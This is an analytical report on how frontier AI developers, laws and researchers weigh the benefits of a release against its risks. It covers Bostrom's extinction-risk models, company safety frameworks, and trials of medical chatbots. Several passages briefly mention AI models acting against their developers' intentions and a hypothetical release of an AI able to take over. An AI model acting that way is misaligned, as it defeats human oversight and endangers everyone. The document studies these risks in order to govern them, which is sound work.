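Bostrom bases his own argument on longer lives. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may die during the operation but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging.

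In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also gives a general version, in which m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life:

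x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. If people valued each year of life 3% less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk would be about 44% even with 1,400 years, because most of the gain lies centuries away.

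Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, because waiting can make the technology safer. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if safety research would cut the risk by more than roughly two percentage points. The best delay in his models is usually a single-digit number of years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress, since there is little need to wait if progress is very fast and little benefit in waiting if it is very slow.

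He expects the fastest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. This is close to the proposed standard, because the most important checks would happen between building a system and releasing it.

Bostrom also models the checks. A system with a catastrophe risk of r fails each test with probability r, and the developer launches when enough tests have gone well. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this plan lets the developer respond to bad results. The tests are crude, though, because a system with a 20% risk passes any one test 80% of the time and three in a row about half the time. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

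The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for himself, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. Someone who is old, sick or poor has more reason to want an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable. If the decision gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier, but the launch would still risk a healthy 20-year-old's life for other people's benefit.

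The simplest model also leaves out how years of life are distributed among people. A plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would approve of that plan, so a higher average is not enough to justify one. The later versions partly meet this objection by giving extra years gradually less value. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

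All of these results also leave out future generations. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### Hendrycks's attack and the reply

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticized a related view, total utilitarianism, in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). Total utilitarians aim for the largest possible sum of wellbeing, regardless of whose it is. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans, and there could be vastly more of them, the largest sum might come from giving them everything. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies could be tempted to risk human extinction for such a future, and that the public has never agreed to that.

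He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which AI systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He grants that perhaps nobody he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and nearly maximizing total happiness. For example, if voters decided to keep AI under human control, a utilitarian might think the decision wasted so much possible happiness that it was right to release an AI able to take over.

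Hendrycks proposes a theory he calls Eigenism, which weights each person's wellbeing by how closely connected one is to them. In the formula for net benefit, these weights would make humans count for more than AI systems, and an imagined population of blissful machines could no longer dominate the sum.

The best reply is that his objection to counting machine happiness does not apply to most of the reasoning he is worried about. Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out digital minds and considers only people who are alive now, but still finds that high risks can be worth taking. A person who cared only about their own family could reach the same conclusion. A utilitarian who counts future generations, however, has a strong reason to give extinction more weight than Bostrom's model does.

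Giving more weight to people we feel connected to has uncomfortable results too, since people often feel closer to those of their own nation or race. A conclusion that most people dislike is not necessarily wrong. Impartial concern for strangers once led people to condemn slavery, a conclusion that slave owners hated.

This reply does not refute Hendrycks's point about who decides. A few employees should not gamble with everyone's lives because of a moral theory that the public rejects, even if that theory were Bostrom's or Jones's. But there is little evidence that many of them would. Hendrycks relies partly on the guess of one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

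### The case for a risk ceiling

A risk ceiling prevents this kind of gamble by ruling out some risks whatever the benefits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on such thresholds too. The limits companies have adopted since then are mostly based on what a model can do, which Raman and colleagues consider an imperfect measure of risk.

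One reason to add a ceiling on risk is that nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. A ceiling is also harder to manipulate, because a company can pass it only by showing that the risk is low. A company can pass a net-benefit test either by reporting a lower risk or by claiming a larger benefit, such as a cure for aging, which is easy to claim.

Because the estimates are so uncertain, Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If the ceiling is one in 10,000 and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer should stop at an estimate of one in 100,000.

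The objection is that any risk ceiling above zero already depends on a trade-off. A ceiling of zero would forbid every release, because nobody can prove that a system carries no risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody would accept that for a photo app, so whoever set the ceiling must have had a greater benefit in mind. A fixed ceiling can also block a release that would do far more good than harm. With a ceiling of one in 100,000, a company could not release a model that saved a million lives at a one-in-50,000 risk of killing eight billion people, even though expected deaths would be only 160,000.

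Supporters of ceilings can accept that a ceiling involves a trade-off and still care who makes it and when. A speed limit also trades lives for time, but drivers can't reset it when they are in a hurry. People can set a ceiling before a product exists and before anyone knows how much money it would make. Those who would bear the risk can help set it, as Raman and colleagues recommend.

The blocked release also looks less attractive if nobody is sure that the risk is one in 50,000. Suppose one in five million and one in 500 are equally plausible. Their average is about one in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. When estimates vary this widely, the highest ones largely determine the expected loss, so even someone who rejects ceilings on risk and relies on the total should be cautious.

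Someone persuaded by Bostrom might object that a ceiling includes only the danger of acting, not of waiting. That objection could matter for the first superintelligence. But a new version of a chatbot will not end aging, so its developer cannot count 170,000 deaths a day as harm from a delay.

A separate ceiling on each release's extinction risk would not be enough, because small risks add up. If 100 releases each carried a risk of one in 1,000, the combined risk would be about 9.5%. To limit the total, the ceiling would have to apply to all companies' releases together, and the companies would need some way to divide it.

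## What AI developers weigh before a release today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each published rules for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Most of these rules limit risk. Only Anthropic and Google also say that the benefits should exceed the harms, and neither publishes a figure for the net benefit of individual releases.

### Anthropic's move away from a ceiling

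In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise in Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, and adopted the aim that its models' benefits to the world should outweigh their harms.

Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

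Part of the ceiling remains in an appendix on competitors, which covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make that argument, Anthropic must at least match their safeguards. These strictest commitments therefore don't apply in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest.

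Under section 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, but usually don't need approval from either.

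When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must analyze the benefits of keeping its models or building stronger ones. These benefits can include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Section 3 does not define a "major role", so whether these requirements apply depends largely on how the chief executive and the officer describe their own reasoning.

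If a developer compares each release only with the risk that already exists, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution to that risk is small. This is a weaker commitment than keeping the risk below a limit.

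The main difference from the proposed standard is timing. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but not a new analysis of its benefits. Because one report covers many models, one product's benefits can also offset another's harms. Suppose a company's coding assistant does $10 billion more good than harm a year and its companion app does $100 million more harm than good. Together they pass easily, even though the company should not have released the app.

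### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines three dangers: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. It states most of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the first risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels show that the risk went up, but not how large a benefit would justify it.

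The discussion of new biological weapons does contain numbers, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarizes. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced group tries to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplied together for ten such groups, these give:

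lowest: 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per decade

highest: 10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 1 in 50 per decade

These match the lowest and highest estimates Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks even the highest may be too low, because governments have tried to build such weapons and dangerous germs have escaped by accident.

The report also gives a way to express the risk in dollars. Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At the highest estimate, the yearly risk is about 0.2%, and Anthropic expects the damage to be at least ten times that of COVID-19. If the figure for the 1% chance is $200 billion, the expected loss at the highest estimate is $400 billion a year. At the lowest estimate, the loss is 400 times smaller, or $1 billion a year.

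To apply a net-benefit test, Anthropic would also need to know how much of this risk its models add. If they were responsible for a tenth of it, the expected harm would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. A benefit of $10 billion a year would be 100 times the harm at the low end of that range and a quarter of it at the high end. To settle the matter, Anthropic therefore has to show that its models do a lot of good and either narrow the range or explain why the high end is implausible.

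The report has a section on benefits, but most of the benefits Mowshowitz lists from it are examples of Anthropic's own good conduct, such as restricting access to a powerful model, refusing some military and surveillance uses, supporting safety laws, publishing information about risks, and working on its models' character and welfare. His list also includes work on beneficial uses of AI, but it gives no figures for any of the items. Good conduct is a benefit if it leads other companies or governments to act more safely, but to measure that benefit, Anthropic would have to estimate how they would have acted without its example.

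The report also acknowledges that Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere. Rivals train their own models on its models' outputs, use Claude in their research and learn from its methods, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. If faster progress is dangerous, as Anthropic believes, this is a harm of the same kind as the benefits it lists, and just as hard to measure.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic concludes its continued AI development passes a "societal cost-benefit test", though it says this could change. Mowshowitz sees merit in both sides of the argument but says the company obviously cannot be objective about it. The conclusion concerns whether Anthropic should keep developing AI at all, so it could be right even if releasing a particular model would be wrong.

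Anthropic has kept at least one model in-house. Axios reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. This doesn't mean that Anthropic found the model would do more harm than good. A model kept in-house can also still be stolen. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and he criticizes Anthropic for treating theft by governments as outside the scope of its security measures.

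In the report, Anthropic also discloses failures that affect how reliable its risk estimates are. For almost a year, it ran some traffic from outside contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons, because the traffic was labeled for internal use. During that time, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with models. Most of them were probably doing ordinary work, and the lapse may have done no harm. But estimates of residual risk depend on the safeguards working, and this one was missing for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since few outsiders could have found it.

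### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases and has had to approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

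METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but an unsupported conclusion about risk does not meet a standard that requires good reason to believe a release is beneficial.

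The second review drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

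Neither review was about benefits. Under the policy, reviewers can dispute any key claim in a report, which could include the claim that benefits justify the risks. But the policy calls for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping terrorists, and they may have no idea how many patients a model helps. Checking the benefits would require economists, doctors and others who study how people use these systems.

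### What Anthropic counts as public benefit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests with benefit to the public. It published its first annual account of that benefit in 2026. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page lists five goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practices universal and backing them with law, strengthening democracy and stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing the benefits with everyone.

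Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and she gives examples. These are more specific than the benefits in the Risk Report, but most measure what people did with Claude rather than how much better off anyone was.

With Claude's help, defenders found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone fixes it and an attacker would otherwise have exploited it. If, for example, developers fixed 60% of the flaws and attackers would have exploited 2% of those, the benefit would be about 400 attacks prevented. If other tools would have found half of the flaws in time, the benefit would fall to about 200. A net figure would also subtract any attacks that criminals carried out with Claude's help and would not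 have carried out without it.

The World Health Organization's Africa office used to take up to a day to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and now takes under an hour. The faster report could save lives if officials were waiting for it to decide where to send vaccines or staff. If they meet once a week, it mainly saves its writers time, which is also useful.

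A team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. The dashboards list over 6,000 women who visited for prenatal care, but only 1,762 who gave birth with a health worker present. Some of the women may have gone to another clinic. The team is still investigating the gap, so Claude has helped find a possible problem but has not yet solved it. To measure the benefit, researchers could introduce the dashboards in some districts before others and compare how many women give birth with a health worker present.

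Amodei also describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom hoped AI would give them more time for life outside work. Such a survey can help developers decide what to count, but it can't measure net benefit because it leaves out people who don't use Claude, some of whom may have lost money to a scam or a job to automation.

Some of the successes in the Public Benefit Report may turn out to have been worth a great deal, but showing that they offset the risks in the Risk Report would require estimating both in comparable terms. The Risk Report also covers mainly possible catastrophes, while the Public Benefit Report covers mostly improvements that people can already see. Smaller harms, such as bad medical advice, can be left out of both.

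Commercial pressure may make it harder for developers to weigh benefits against harms. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the pressure to deliver profits will test Anthropic's commitment to humanity's benefit when the company goes public, and that its filing for the share sale leaves it some "wiggle room".

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework in effect sets an upper limit on risk. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches a "High" level of ability in one of these areas, OpenAI can release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during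 development.

The Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the safeguards, may recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. It bases this decision on the risk of severe harm, and a larger benefit does not raise the amount of risk allowed. That limit is not numerical, so the group and the company's leaders must judge what level of risk is "sufficiently" low.

A clause in OpenAI's policy lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement would let outsiders see the decision, but the clause doesn't specifically require the board's approval, whereas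 Anthropic's policy does for decisions based on marginal risk.

Google has a net-benefit test in its AI Principles, which are separate from its rules on catastrophic risk. The principles, revised in February 2025, commit the company to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". As written, this is stricter than the proposed standard, because benefits that only just exceed the risks would not be enough. It also applies to Google's AI in general, not just to frontier models. The principles don't specify how to calculate the benefits and risks or what evidence to publish.

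Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a more detailed procedure. The September 2025 version sets capability levels for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a misuse level, the developers must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. The framework also warns that some safeguards do little good unless all developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do.

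Under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework that Meta introduced in 2026, the company identifies a model's anticipated benefits at an early stage, but its decision on release depends on residual risk. Listing benefits early could help Meta decide whether a model is worth building, or which safeguards would destroy its usefulness, but it doesn't show whether the finished model will do more good than harm. Meta's 2025 framework included a marginal test, since it treated a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that made an existing method of attack somewhat easier might not have counted as critical.

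| Company | Harms covered | Benefits considered | Method of weighing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons, high-stakes misalignment, automated research | In Risk Reports, for the company's models together | Judgment on whether benefits justify risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
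| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Not part of the release test | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize severe harm | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | In its general AI Principles | Safety case for dangerous capabilities; no published method for benefits | A governance body inside the company |
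| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Listed early | Judgment on residual risk | A leadership team, under the 2025 framework |

Companies have a reasonable argument for leaving benefits out of release decisions. A limit on catastrophic risk is meant to hold however attractive the product is, and a team that also had to consider sales and users' enthusiasm might find reasons to make exceptions. But the frameworks don't require anyone to check whether a model that stays within the limit does more good than harm in ordinary use.

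### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier models requires a developer to show that a release will be beneficial. The closest European rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

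The code's safety chapter requires companies to define in advance which systemic risks they will accept, with a margin for uncertainty, and to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It names four kinds of risk: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, including threats to public health and fundamental rights, so the chapter covers more than most of the companies' own frameworks. But companies set their own criteria, and they can meet them without showing that the model does any good.

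California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a report on each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not limit how much risk a model may pose, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

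That power could give legal force to a net-benefit test if a company wrote one into the framework it publishes under SB 53. However, Anthropic says it handles the law's requirements in separate documents, so its own aim of net benefit appears in a voluntary policy and isn't automatically enforceable.

Under SB 53's baseline rule, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. The other source can't be another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like the ones behind chatbots. A developer can therefore discount the risk of revealing a dangerous fact because it is in a library book, but not because a rival's chatbot would also reveal it. The law is stricter on this point than OpenAI's framework.

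New York came closest to requiring developers to weigh benefits against harms. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In negligence law, whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how burdensome it would be to avoid, so a court might have considered the benefits lost by delaying a release. The state dropped the prohibition when it amended the act to resemble California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

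Anthropic (2026) wants governments to go further. Its Advanced AI Framework would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. These duties would improve the evidence about the worst harms, but a developer could fulfill all of them without knowing whether its model helps its users.

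### Harms below the catastrophic threshold

Companies deal with more common harms in other policies. Anthropic addresses them through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts rather than its scaling policy, and says it separately assesses subjects including discrimination, child safety and election integrity. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would handle that risk through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

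This division of labor makes sense up to a point. The people who test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons are not the best judges of how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager, and a minor flaw shouldn't need the board's attention. But usage policies mostly restrict what people do with a model. They can forbid fraud, but they don't help when an honest person asks an allowed question and gets a dangerous answer. Tests of the model's behavior can catch some of those answers, although a good score doesn't show whether users are better off overall.

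Rules for catastrophes also miss harms that add up slowly. If a chatbot wrongly reassured 10,000 people with stroke symptoms over a year and 1,000 of them died, the deaths would far exceed the 50 in California's definition. But they would come from separate conversations, so the law would probably not treat them as a single incident. OpenAI's framework counts harm to thousands of people as severe, but it tracks only a few dangers, and bad medical advice is not one of them.

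## What trials can show before a release

Premise 3 is that enough evidence is available before wide release. Researchers can gather four main kinds of evidence, each harder to get than the last: benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test cases), experts' reviews of a system's answers, trials in which ordinary people use the system, and randomized trials in normal practice. Good results from one kind of test have often failed to carry over to the next.

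### Benchmarks

Most medical benchmarks test knowledge with exam questions, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist at Stanford for advice, with details changed to protect the patients. It lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases. Three physicians rated how much each action would help or hurt the patient, and how much harm could come from leaving out a good one. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most extreme rating.

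In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and sending her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

Advice from 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A company that counted only false statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors. Users can't easily notice omissions either, because an incomplete answer looks much like a complete one.

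Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. But a doctor with a difficult patient would do something, so Wu and colleagues also tested 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems did alone, partly because they left out some of the AI's good suggestions. Because this comparison uses an overall score for each plan, it does not show how often the doctors' own plans risked severe harm. A developer would need to know that before claiming that its system was safer than a doctor.

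The overall score counts a moderate error as eight times as bad as a mild one, and a severe error as 24 times as bad. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable. That is a good reason to use them for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that patients would accept 24 mild errors to avoid a severe one.

A benchmark is easy to run again whenever a model changes. An automated grader checked the answers against the physicians' ratings, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. Matching an answer to a list that doctors have already rated is probably easier than judging it from scratch.

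The 24.6% figure doesn't predict how many patients would be harmed, because the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, the grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it, and in practice a doctor would decide whether to act on the advice. A benchmark like this can rule out a bad model or detect an update that makes a model worse, but it can't show that anyone's health improves.

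### Doctors reading the answers

Doctors who read a whole answer can catch mistakes that an automated grader misses because nobody listed them in advance. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to four public chatbots in late 2024, typing them in as a patient might. The questions included "How do I get rid of my headache?" and "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each answer rated 5% to 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot, meaning that acting on them could cause harm.

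Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so some ratings may reflect how strict that physician was. The study also didn't include doctors' written answers to the same questions. If 8% of doctors' answers had been unsafe, the best chatbot would have been safer than a doctor and the worst more dangerous.

The reviewers also had to judge a single reply to a very short question. If asked about a baby's fever, a doctor would first want to know the baby's age, since a fever in a newborn is an emergency. A chatbot that asked for the age might do better in a real conversation than one that guessed, but a single reply gives only limited evidence of how either would do.

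### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The Mount Sinai researchers who criticized ChatGPT Health tested it in January 2026, days after OpenAI introduced the earlier version. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, gender and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. These variations produced 960 answers, which the researchers compared with the level of urgency three physicians had chosen. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot did well on cases of medium urgency but recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of nonurgent cases.

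The 52% figure rests on few cases. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and that most of the errors involved asthma. There seem to have been only four emergency descriptions, each in 16 versions, so the 52% would be 33 of 64 answers. As the reviewer noted, the differences between versions barely changed the results, so the 64 answers were not independent tests.

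In response to the reviews, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and collected 128 more answers. The reviewer thought the chatbot did quite well on these. If it got all 128 right, the combined error rate would be 33 of 192, or 17%. Both 52% and 17% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the error rate for real users.

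The format of a test can also affect its result. The researchers told the chatbot to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave five other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

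This does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in Australia, where it was unavailable. When they used the original study's exact prompts, GPT-5.2 got every emergency right even with the letters, and some models did worse without the exam instructions. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that real patients give less complete information than the test did, so real performance is unlikely to be better. But real patients can also answer follow-up questions. The original study is most useful as a stress test, which finds weaknesses for the developer to fix but doesn't measure how often they matter.

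### People using the system

Researchers need human participants to find out what happens in real conversations. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and gave them medical scenarios to act out. In one, a student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

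| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Compared with the control group | worse | no significant difference |

The models could answer most of the questions correctly, but people didn't benefit from that ability. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and users were poor at telling which was right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

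Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while their users got fewer than 20% of the corresponding scenarios right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models pretending to be patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were related only weakly or not at all to how real people did on the same scenarios. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated users may therefore overestimate how well it works and misjudge where the problems are.

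The study has two main weaknesses. The participants were acting, so they didn't feel a real patient's fear or know how the pain felt. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions and giving one clear recommendation. A developer could find out by running a similar study. Data collection for this one took less than two months, and each participant received £2.25.

### Clinics in Nairobi

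The next step is to test a system on real patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has done this twice with AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. The tool checks the officers' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal marks a possible danger, and the officer has to read the warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

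The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Outside physicians reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. But when the clinics called patients about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be chance.

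OpenAI paid for this study and took part in the analysis. The study also judged care from notes, and a tool that prompts officers to write better notes can make their care look better than it is. A stricter trial had to measure what happened to patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results of that trial, which ran between April and July 2025 with money from the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officers did not.

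The officers without AI did slightly better in the raw figures, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish that the tool helps patients, although experts again judged the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with it.

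One explanation is that the officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. Another is that most patients in primary care recover anyway, which leaves little room for a tool to reduce failures. The tool may also prevent harm that matters enormously to one patient but hardly changes the average in a 14-day count. A Penda officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

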